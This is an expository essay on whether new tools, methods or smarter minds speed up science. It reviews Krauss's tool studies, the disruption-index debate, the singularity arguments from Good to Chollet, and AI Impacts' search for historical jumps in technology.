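Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, also looked at where new tools come from, picking out the ten that had contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries, from X-ray diffraction in 1912 to PCR, a method of copying DNA, in 1985. Inventors generally built them to get round a limit of an earlier tool, which is Price's pattern of ceilings on a small scale. Arne Tiselius, for example, developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, partly because the ultracentrifuge could not separate proteins well enough.

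Most of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 in 2025 prices. This is still consistent with Ekers's account, since the first version of an instrument can be cheap even if later versions need government funding. However, the choice of ten favours older tools, because their prizes have had longer to accumulate, and eight of the ten date from 1912 to 1946.

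### What a list of successes leaves out

Krauss's claim that every discovery needed a sophisticated tool depends on a very broad definition of a tool, which includes mathematical and statistical methods. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes therefore counts as a discovery made with a tool, although he used no instrument and made no observation. Dyson would have called it driven by a concept. With a definition this broad, it is hard to imagine a modern discovery that would count against Krauss, though he could reply that mathematics extends what people can think, as a telescope extends what they can see. The result for scientific fields has a similar weakness, since about a quarter of them, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, are named after a tool and could not have existed before it.

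Nearly all modern scientists use instruments, including those who discover nothing important. Almost all biologists, for example, have used a microscope or a centrifuge, whether or not they won a Nobel Prize. To show that tools cause discoveries, researchers would have to compare scientists who had a new tool with similar scientists who did not.

The lists also contain only successes, so Krauss's figure of 95 out of 100 does not establish whether new tools raise the chance of a major discovery. Suppose that 95 out of 100 major discoveries followed a new tool, and that the other five came from 50 projects without one, a success rate of 10%. If inventors built 500 new tools in the same period, 19% of them led to a major discovery, nearly double the rate for projects without a new tool. If they built 50,000, fewer than one in 500 did, which is far below that rate.

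*Discovery tools* compares 149 Nobel-winning methods with 384 other Nobel-winning discoveries, so even its comparison group contains only successes. Krauss can show, for example, that inventors of tools were more often interdisciplinary, but not how many interdisciplinary inventors built tools that nobody used.

Leaving out failures can also make delays look too short. Krauss cites the detection of gravitational waves in 2015, the year the upgraded LIGO detectors began observing. But Joseph Weber had built detectors in the 1960s, and his claims to have found the waves did not hold up. The original LIGO observed between 2002 and 2010 and detected nothing. A list of all gravitational-wave detectors would show about half a century of failure before the success. Similarly, physicists had worked with discharge tubes for about twenty years before Röntgen discovered X-rays.

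A better study would start with the tools. Researchers could list every new kind of telescope, microscope or detector from a given period, perhaps using patents and instrument journals, and follow each for the same number of years to learn how often a tool leads to a discovery and how long that takes. They could also test whether anything known at the start, such as a large gain in sensitivity, distinguishes the successful tools. Krauss's advice to speed up science by building more tools may be right, but without this information his data can't show how much it would help.

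### Comparing the same scientists with and without a facility

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, made roughly the right comparison for large facilities such as synchrotrons and neutron sources. They collected 310,086 papers based on work at 88 facilities, then added about three million other papers with the same last authors. The last author usually leads the team, so the study largely compares scientists' facility-based papers with other papers they led.

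The study counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that scientists rarely cite together. After adjusting for field, year, team size and other differences, it estimated that 37.92% of papers from the facilities were novel, compared with 36.41% of other papers. In the physical sciences, where scientists use the facilities most, the facility papers were slightly less interdisciplinary than the others.

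A gap of 1.5 percentage points is much smaller than one would expect from the claim that tools set the pace of science. The study is not a fair test of that claim, though, because most of the papers come from routine use of established facilities, and Krauss and Harwit were writing about the first use of something new. It also can't fully separate cause from selection, because the facilities choose among competing proposals and scientists may save their most unusual ideas for them. An odd combination of journals is also much less than a discovery. Still, the study includes a large number of papers that similar people wrote without the tool, which Krauss's lists lack.

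### The rise of methods papers

*The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, June 2026) examines what share of papers mainly contribute a new method, such as a technique, an algorithm or an instrument. It covers 3,117,335 papers from the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture, published between 1980 and 2019. The sample runs from the most cited 1% to the least cited 1%, which avoids the problem of studying only famous work.

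There were too many papers to read, about three million, so the researchers trained a program to sort them. They chose ten pairs of journals, each with one journal that specialises in methods, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods*, and one that covers the same field more generally. From the 180,454 papers in these journals, the program learned which words in titles and abstracts are typical of the methods journals. It sorted papers from the twenty journals correctly 93.9% of the time.

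The share of methods papers rose from about 20% to about 40%. Among the most cited 1% of papers, the share had been growing by 0.11 percentage points a year, but between 1988 and 1991 it grew by 3.42 points a year. That three-year gain of about ten points would have taken more than ninety years at the earlier rate, which would make it a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. Krauss and colleagues attribute the change mainly to cheap computers, digital instruments, large datasets and the early internet.

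The evidence for a sudden rise around 1990 is weaker than the evidence for a doubling over forty years. The program analyzes abstracts, and Web of Science, the database behind the result, began to include authors' abstracts routinely only in 1991. Krauss and colleagues excluded papers without a title, abstract or date, which they put at under 3% of the total, but they give no separate figure for the 1980s, when missing abstracts would matter most. Their second database, Scopus, can't resolve this doubt because its coverage is comprehensive only from the mid-1990s.

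The program may also have picked up a change in vocabulary. Some of the journals it was trained on are recent, such as *Methods in Ecology and Evolution*, which began in 2010. If words such as "software" and "dataset" are typical of these journals, the program will label more papers as methods papers as those words spread through all of science. The accuracy figure can't rule this out, because it measures how well the program identifies the type of journal, not whether a paper's main contribution is a method. When the team gave the same task to one of OpenAI's language models, it was right only 57.6% of the time, or 63.7% with examples. The model may have been bad at the task, or many papers in general journals may look like methods papers to an ordinary reader, and many in methods journals may look like general papers.

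Even if the numbers are right, a share of papers does not measure knowledge. Ten papers describing slightly different ways to analyse the same data count for more than one paper that discovers a new particle. The share would also rise if scientists began publishing separate papers on methods they once described inside other papers. Over the whole period, methods papers made up between 30% and 50% of the papers at every citation level, including the least cited 1%. Many new methods attract almost no attention, so the study includes some of the failures that are missing from the lists of discoveries.

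Most of this evidence comes from one researcher and a few collaborators, and independent checks are scarce. *The Rise of Methods-Driven Science* (2026), a related article by the same three authors, was accepted the day after submission, following what the journal calls editorial review. Krauss collected his results in a book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026). Evans reviewed it enthusiastically in *Nature* and concluded that AI is most useful as a designer of scientific tools. Lutz Bornmann, Krauss's co-author on the study of three million papers, reviewed it in *Scientometrics*.

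### The disruption index

Other researchers have used citations to study whether papers break with earlier work as often as they used to. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the disruption index, or CD index. The idea is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite the paper without citing the work it was based on. If the paper builds on the earlier work, they will tend to cite both.

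To calculate the index for a paper, one looks at the papers published in the following years, usually five. Let $F$ be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $B$ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $R$ the number that cite only its references. Then

$$CD = \frac{F - B}{F + B + R}$$

The index runs from −1 for a paper that only consolidates earlier work to 1 for one that completely displaces it. If six later papers cite a paper but not its references, two cite both, and two cite only the references, the paper's index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

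A new tool can transform a science and still count as consolidation. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 paper gave physicists and chemists one of their most widely used methods for calculating the properties of molecules and solids, yet it scores −0.22, compared with 0.62 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA. Kohn and Sham's paper built on one from the year before, and people who use the method often cite both, which lowers the score.

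Park and his colleagues found that the average index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. In the social sciences it fell from 0.52 to 0.04, and in the physical sciences from 0.36 to 0. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed roughly constant. The average fell because the number of other papers grew enormously, though many news reports took the fall to mean that science was running out of breakthroughs. If the index is right, the exponential growth in papers that Price described did not bring exponential growth in disruptive papers.

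Vincent Holst and four colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing references had caused the decline. If the database lost the reference list of the paper in the example above, the eight papers that cite it would all seem to cite it alone, and the two that cite only its references would drop out. The index would rise from 0.4 to 8/8, a perfect 1. Records without references are more common among older papers, so they raise the early averages and produce a fall as the records improve. Holst and his colleagues found that most of the papers and patents listed without references actually had some. They also reported that a plotting error had hidden these records in the original charts, though the analysis still included them.

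Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They excluded the records without references, used their critics' preferred dataset and version of the index, and still found a statistically significant decline. They said the critics' own regression, designed to correct for the problem, showed a decline too. They also objected that the critics' dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as theirs, because it included types of document with poor records.

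The reply shows that missing references do not explain the whole decline, but it doesn't restore the original drop of over 90%, because even a small fall can be statistically significant across millions of papers. Reference lists have also grown longer, as Alexander Petersen and two colleagues pointed out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024). The more references a paper has, the more likely later authors are to cite one of them along with it, which lowers the index even if science hasn't changed. Park's team had tried to correct for this with adjusted versions of the index and simulated citation networks, but the two sides still disagree about whether such corrections work.

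Munjung Kim, Sadamori Kojaku of Binghamton University and Yong-Yeol Ahn showed that the index can also give contradictory results when two teams make the same discovery at about the same time. Their study was published in *Science Advances* on 1 April 2026, having first circulated in 2025 as *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Suppose that the second team's paper cites the first team's, and that ten later papers cite both and nothing older. The first paper scores 1, the highest possible score. Because the second paper cites the first, all ten later papers count as citing both the second paper and one of its references, which gives it the lowest possible score, −1.

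Their alternative uses a neural network to give each paper two positions on a map of science, one based on the earlier work it draws on and the other on the later work that draws on it. A paper counts as disruptive if the two positions are far apart. This measure identifies Nobel-winning papers better than the old index, and it can find pairs of papers that made the same breakthrough. It might therefore help test Krauss's claim that several people with the same new tool could have made the same discovery. If he is right, such pairs should become more common soon after a new instrument comes into use.

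## Early singularity arguments and the need for new science, 1965 to 2012

In Krauss's account, new tools set the pace of discovery, but people still have to build and use them. The first writers on the technological singularity imagined a machine that could do both. They disagreed about whether anyone could build one without first learning much more about how minds work.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

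I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.
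2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still.
4. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Only the first premise depends on human science. Good wrote that designers would need to "understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons store memories and meanings. But he did not think the designers needed a complete theory. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, which could learn what words mean from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. The designers would find the right settings by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment.

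Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they might need little more than money to build an ultraintelligent one. He considered it fairly probable that they could do so for twice the cost.

He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong because the improvements might shrink with each generation of machines. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points.

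### Vinge's argument from hardware

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the argument a date and a different starting point. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and will probably continue to do so.
2. With enough hardware, people will create greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years.
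3. Greater intelligence makes progress faster, including progress towards still greater intelligence.
4. Therefore progress will run away, and people cannot foresee what comes after.

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought the first three depended largely on better hardware.

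The second premise barely covers software. Vinge expected programmers to make many false starts, so he thought superhuman machines would come only after hardware was considerably more powerful than the brain. But he didn't say that programmers would need a theory of the mind. He imagined researchers "just tweaking some parameters" and being astonished when their latest model woke up. In that case the capability would come before the understanding, as it did with Newcomen's engine.

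He supported the third premise with an analogy. Natural selection can test variations only in the real world, whereas people can test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds should bring a similar gain. However, a simulation helps only if somebody already knows the rules it should follow. Engineers can test a bridge on a computer because they know how steel behaves, but physicists had to build a collider to find the mass of the Higgs boson.

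Vinge also described how he could be wrong. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware of 1993 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a human brain. Hardware might then stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complicated design work and progress would still depend on human skill.

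### Drexler on discoveries and devices

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler distinguished scientific discovery from engineering design. Nobody can predict the content of a discovery, because anyone who could state it would already have made it. But engineers can design a device long before anyone can build it, as long as it relies on known physics. Drexler called this exploratory engineering.

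Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) gives space rockets as an example. In the early twentieth century, engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. They lacked the metalworking techniques to make such structures, but those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. The first did in 1957.

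A design of this kind shows what is possible but not when anyone will build it. Drexler applied the method to nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley later argued that such machines could not work as Drexler described. Both men appealed to known physics and chemistry, so it can be hard to tell whether a design stays within known science.

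Even a sound design needs tools to build it. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a later book by Drexler and two colleagues, describes proteins as promising parts for the first molecular machines. Characterising a single protein had once taken a whole career, partly because researchers struggled to get enough material. The chapter attributes chronic underinvestment in tools to the habit of giving prizes for discoveries rather than for tools. Krauss makes a similar complaint.

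Drexler's distinction supports Vinge's third premise, because fast simulation would speed up the design of devices much more than it would speed up discovery. It gives less support to the second. Rocket engineers could use known equations to calculate the thrust they needed, but in 1986 nobody had equations for how much computing makes a machine intelligent, so people could not derive forecasts of superhuman AI from known science.

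### The 1998 exchange: would smarter designers speed up progress?

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list.

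Hanson's own comment challenged the weakest part of the argument for runaway growth, the assumption that after an engineer becomes 1% smarter, the next 1% is no harder to find. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores had risen greatly but steadily over the twentieth century. Computers had made chip designers much more productive for decades, but chips had not improved any faster, because designing them had also become harder.

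Hanson also distinguished a one-time increase in output from a change in its growth rate. Faster or cleverer thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once, but output does not necessarily grow faster afterwards.

On the email list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed a calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that computers as capable as people take over the research. They need two years for the first doubling. Now they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

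$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

This is hyperbolic growth.

Hanson asked what the speed of progress was supposed to depend on. If it depended on humanity's total thinking power, the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have brought a matching change in how quickly computers improved, but it had not. If it depended on the number of people doing hardware research, doubling that number next year should halve the doubling time of hardware performance, and it surely would not. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This feedback loop had so far been exponential, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive.

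Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback. He called it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. This does not really answer Hanson's objection about the strength of the feedback, because adding more sources of feedback does not show how much harder each improvement becomes.

The two sides also had different ideas of what counts as fast. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers might soon do most of the world's thinking and multiply the world's ability to solve problems. Hanson replied that the economy might then double every two years, growing about 41% a year, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Most economists would find that growth rate astonishing.

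### Bottlenecks and abruptness

Other commentators doubted that intelligence was the only thing holding progress back. The philosopher Max More argued that even a very fast mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

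Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about the future of technology, argued that if programmers can model the mind of a small insect, a computer a million times faster gives them only a very fast insect mind. To get anything cleverer, they need better methods of design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought design would also limit nanotechnology, because people who could build almost anything would still have to design it. He therefore did not expect nanotechnology to cause a singularity without superhuman intelligence.

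Vinge agreed with Bostrom. He also denied that anything had to become infinite, and wrote that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. On the email list, he ranked a very abrupt takeoff first among the possibilities. He ranked no singularity second, a scenario in which people never get beyond ordinary software engineering and fail to manage its complexity.

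For this second case he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", Moore's law being the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He did not claim that it was true. If $S$ is the greatest possible effectiveness of software, $H$ is the power of the hardware and $k$ is a constant, the rule is

$$S = k \log H$$

Each doubling of $H$ adds the same amount to $S$. Exponential progress in hardware therefore gives only linear progress in what computers can do, much like Rescher's law for science.

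Vinge suggested watching how people build large systems. He would bet on the Counterpoint if they kept specifying every step of a program, and on the singularity if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology. In the second case, he thought the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms in ten or fifteen years.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Ray Kurzweil relied on history more than Good or Vinge did. According to his law of accelerating returns, each technology improves along an S-curve, and as it approaches its limit people replace it with another that starts its own S-curve from a higher level. Progress across the whole series can therefore stay exponential. In computing he counted five such technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. The price of a calculation fell throughout, although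 no single technology could have kept it falling for so long.

The chart of particle accelerators has the same structure, but its succession of technologies eventually broke down. Kurzweil's law does not guarantee that the next technology will arrive in time.

Kurzweil thought the rate of exponential growth was itself growing. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints, he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its beginning. One can get this figure by doubling the rate every decade and counting each decade at its final rate:

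$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1{,}024) = 20{,}460$$

The sum is easy, but its unit, a year of progress, is clear when applied to chip prices and unclear when applied to progress in everything.

To extend the law beyond computing, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between them shrank in a nearly straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, as they would if progress were accelerating towards the present. Critics objected that the line depended on which milestones he chose, because people remember recent events in more detail.

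If somebody picks one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before and the chart shows a straight line. A writer in 1500 who chose milestones the same way would have drawn the same line and concluded that history was speeding up towards 1500. Kurzweil had partly answered this objection by using fifteen lists from different sources. This reduces the effect of his own preferences, but the people who compiled the lists all lived in the present and may have shared a bias towards recent events.

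Chislenko had made a related point in 1998. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed too. Next they plotted the expansion into space, but before that expansion had time to slow, they moved on to computer memory and speed. Vinge granted this but thought computing was a special case because it is plausibly connected to creating superhuman intelligence.

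In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. His case is strongest for computer hardware, where anyone can check the data on prices and speeds. Those data alone could not show that software would keep up.

### The complexity brake

Kurzweil had predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in October 2011 with *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster computers would need much cleverer software, and that writing it would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. In their view, brain science would have to speed up enormously to meet Kurzweil's date.

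They thought it would not, because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the remaining problem keeps growing. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had made a similar argument a year earlier. Decoding the last tenth of the human genome was about as hard as decoding the first, so exponentially better machines finished the job quickly. In speech recognition, by contrast, each further 1% of improvement might be ten times harder than the one before. Tools that double in power every year take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so each further 1% would take about 3.3 years, and progress would be linear.

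Allen and Greaves also argued that science advances irregularly. For example, nobody could have predicted when scientists would discover long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons. This irregularity is a good reason to distrust a precise date for the singularity, but a weaker reason to expect a late one, since an unexpected breakthrough can also come early.

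Allen and Greaves considered whether engineers could do without a full theory of the brain, either by scanning a brain and copying it or by building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that a scan is not enough without knowing how the parts behave, and that AI research was advancing too slowly to build an equivalent by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out both options step by step.

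Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disagreed that copying a brain requires understanding it, because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. But to simulate a system, somebody has to understand its parts, if not the whole. Biologists published the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but a wiring diagram doesn't show the strength of each connection or how a neuron responds to its inputs.

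AI Impacts found the argument hard to judge because Allen and Greaves had not measured progress in either field. Saying that a goal is far away and progress is slow does not show that nobody will reach it by 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had ignored the arguments of his 2005 book. One of those arguments was that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because the human genome contains that design. Kurzweil estimated that the genome would fit into 30 to 100 million bytes without its many repetitions, which by his figures makes the design about a billion times simpler than the brain.

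This limits how much information the design contains, but it is weak evidence of how hard the design is to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied their consequences for centuries. Biologists would also have to understand the chemistry of the cell in which the genome works.

Kurzweil had better evidence that software improves. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The example covered only one kind of well-defined problem, but it showed that software could improve faster than hardware without help from brain science.

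### Chollet's linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet went further than Allen and Greaves, arguing that science as a whole advances linearly although the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet nobody would say physicists understood their subject fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, but he thought libraries of algorithms had become only a few times better.

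He explained this with a simple model. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the most total impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

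Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so that exponentially growing effort gives linear progress. The three figures do not quite fit an exponential decline, because if impact had kept falling at the rate it fell between the first two researchers, the third would have achieved about 120. The decline follows partly from the assumption that a field has a fixed stock of discoveries. Chollet recognised that new ideas open new fields, but he expected those ideas to run out in the same way.

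He then applied the model to an AI that improves itself. The AI works at a speed proportional to its total knowledge, so each discovery makes it faster, but each is also worth less than the one before. Suppose the first discovery is worth 1 and every later one is worth half as much as the last. Total knowledge can never reach 2, so the AI can never work even twice as fast as it did after its first discovery. Its tenth discovery is worth only 1/512, and progress slows toward zero.

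If every discovery were worth as much as the first, the same model would give exponential growth. So the result depends on how quickly discoveries lose value, a rate Chollet assumed rather than measured. He also conceded that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available. That early growth might last long enough to change the world, even if the AI stagnated later.

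Chollet told readers to treat the model as something they had read on a random blog. He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who had been one of the thirteen commentators on Vinge, provided data for his claim. Economists have since measured research productivity in several industries.

### AI without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves were largely right about the pace of brain science. In 2024, researchers published a map of the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Neuroscientists still have no general theory of how the brain produces thought.

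AI developers made rapid progress anyway. A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers give it text and have it predict the next word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. They usually then train it further with rewards for good answers. The model picks up grammar and a great deal of knowledge without anyone writing down the rules, and researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside it.

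These systems hold conversations and write software. They can also infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance, a test that Allen and Greaves proposed. A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* predicted at the time that once AI could do this, "Strong AI" would probably not be far off.

So a scientific understanding of cognition was not a precondition for AI of this ability. Good came closer than Allen and Greaves, since he expected a large neural network to learn meaning from experience. He was wrong about the date and about the miniature radio transmitters he thought might connect the artificial neurons. The sign Vinge had suggested watching for appeared almost on schedule, in October 2012, when a trained neural network won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. This was fourteen years after Vinge's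 prediction and two months after Chollet's essay.

Developers did need new knowledge, including efficient training algorithms and better neural network designs. Some of their early ideas came from studies of neurons and animal vision, which fits Good's claim that designers would have to understand somewhat more about the brain. But much of what they learned was practical knowledge of what works, closer to what the early steam engineers knew than to a science of thought.

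The forecast that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045 could still be right, since Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake would slow AI research too. Hanson's objection also still applies, because it does not depend on a theory of the brain. Even if people built a machine without understanding it, each improvement the machine made to its own design could be harder than the last.

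## The search for jumps in historical technology, 2015 to 2021

Kurzweil argued that technology follows a smooth curve, while Allen and Greaves argued that science advances irregularly. Both sides chose their own examples, and neither counted how often a technology leaps far ahead of its trend. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to find out between 2015 and 2020. They wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance abruptly, and hoped the history of other technologies would give them a starting estimate.

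### How the team looked for jumps

The team collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some were answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, and others came from Google Images searches for graphs with a sudden rise. The team also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

For each suggestion they investigated, the researchers looked for quantities that people might care about and that someone had recorded over time. If someone told them that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997, for example, they might look up the hooks' strength, their cost and how many fish one could catch. They avoided quantities that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found a cheap shop.

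They then compared each new record with the trend before it:

$$\text{lead} = \frac{\text{new level} - \text{last level}}{\text{earlier growth per year}} - \text{years since the last level}$$

In the group's example, a quantity growing by 2 units a year gains 200 extra units, which is 100 years of growth at the earlier rate. If the quantity stood at 600 and a new development took it to 800 five years later, subtracting those five years leaves a lead of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms. Growth of a third of one percent a year also adds 2 units at a level of 600, but it would take the quantity to 800 in about 86 years, so the lead is about 81 years.

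Because of the subtraction, catching up does not count as a jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's expected progress comes at once, the lead is zero, although people at the time would probably find the change abrupt.

The team recorded every lead of more than ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. A researcher then judged which ones were robust. As AI Impacts explains, the team calculated the earlier growth from the first and last points of a trend rather than fitting a line through all the points. The result therefore depends heavily on when one thinks the trend began.

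### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, and 20 of the trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. They found 88 discontinuities from 63 events, because one event can show up in several trends. For instance, the earliest Egyptian pyramid counts once in each of three slightly different lists of tall structures.

Of the 88 discontinuities, 39 were large, but the team judged only 14 to be both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the ten events that produced these 14. The table adds the size of each lead, taken from the group's other pages.

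| Event | Date | What jumped | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working transatlantic cable | 1866 | Speed of the same message | 1,335 |
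| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

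Some of these jumps were much less useful than one would expect from the numbers. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the 1858 transatlantic cable needed 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. At that speed, a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and no working cable crossed the Atlantic for the next eight years, mostly because the promoter, Cyrus Field, struggled to raise money for another.

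The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, while the previous record was about one mile. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. The German army used it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. If so, the altitude record depended more on demand for high-flying shells than on the technical ability to make them.

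Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed closely on new discoveries in basic physics. Othmar Ammann, who designed the George Washington Bridge, did rely on a new theory, but it was an engineering theory that a long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight helps keep it still. Most suspension bridges had spans about 60 times the thickness of the deck, while the span of his bridge was about 350 times the thickness.

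Grace looked quickly at a list of scientific discoveries and estimated that about seventy from the twentieth century were as important as high-temperature superconductivity. Most apparently did not produce a jump in technical capability, although her team did not check each one.

### The Eiffel Tower against two trends

The size of a lead can depend on small choices about what to compare. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time.

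Over more than four thousand years, the record for the tallest structure rose only from 146.5 metres, the height of the largest Egyptian pyramid, to 169.3 metres, the height of the Washington Monument, finished in 1884. At that rate, it would have taken thousands more years to reach the Eiffel Tower's 300 metres.

In the meantime, though, several tall church spires had been lost, and the tallest structure still standing was often lower than the old record. In 1874 it was the church of St Nikolai in Hamburg, at 147.3 metres. The Washington Monument, completed ten years later, was 22 metres taller, which is a growth rate of 2.2 metres a year. The Eiffel Tower added another 130.7 metres, or about 59 years of growth at that rate. It came only five years after the monument, so it was about 54 years ahead of the trend.

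The second comparison seems more sensible for judging what builders could do in 1889, because a record from ancient Egypt is weak evidence of the pace of nineteenth-century engineering. The group judged the 54-year lead to be robust, but not the 10,000-year one.

### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) calculates the ship's capacity as 22,990 tons, using an old British formula based on length and width.

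The group had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships. This is a reasonable substitute because the *Persia*, the largest ship in the world three years earlier, was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest.

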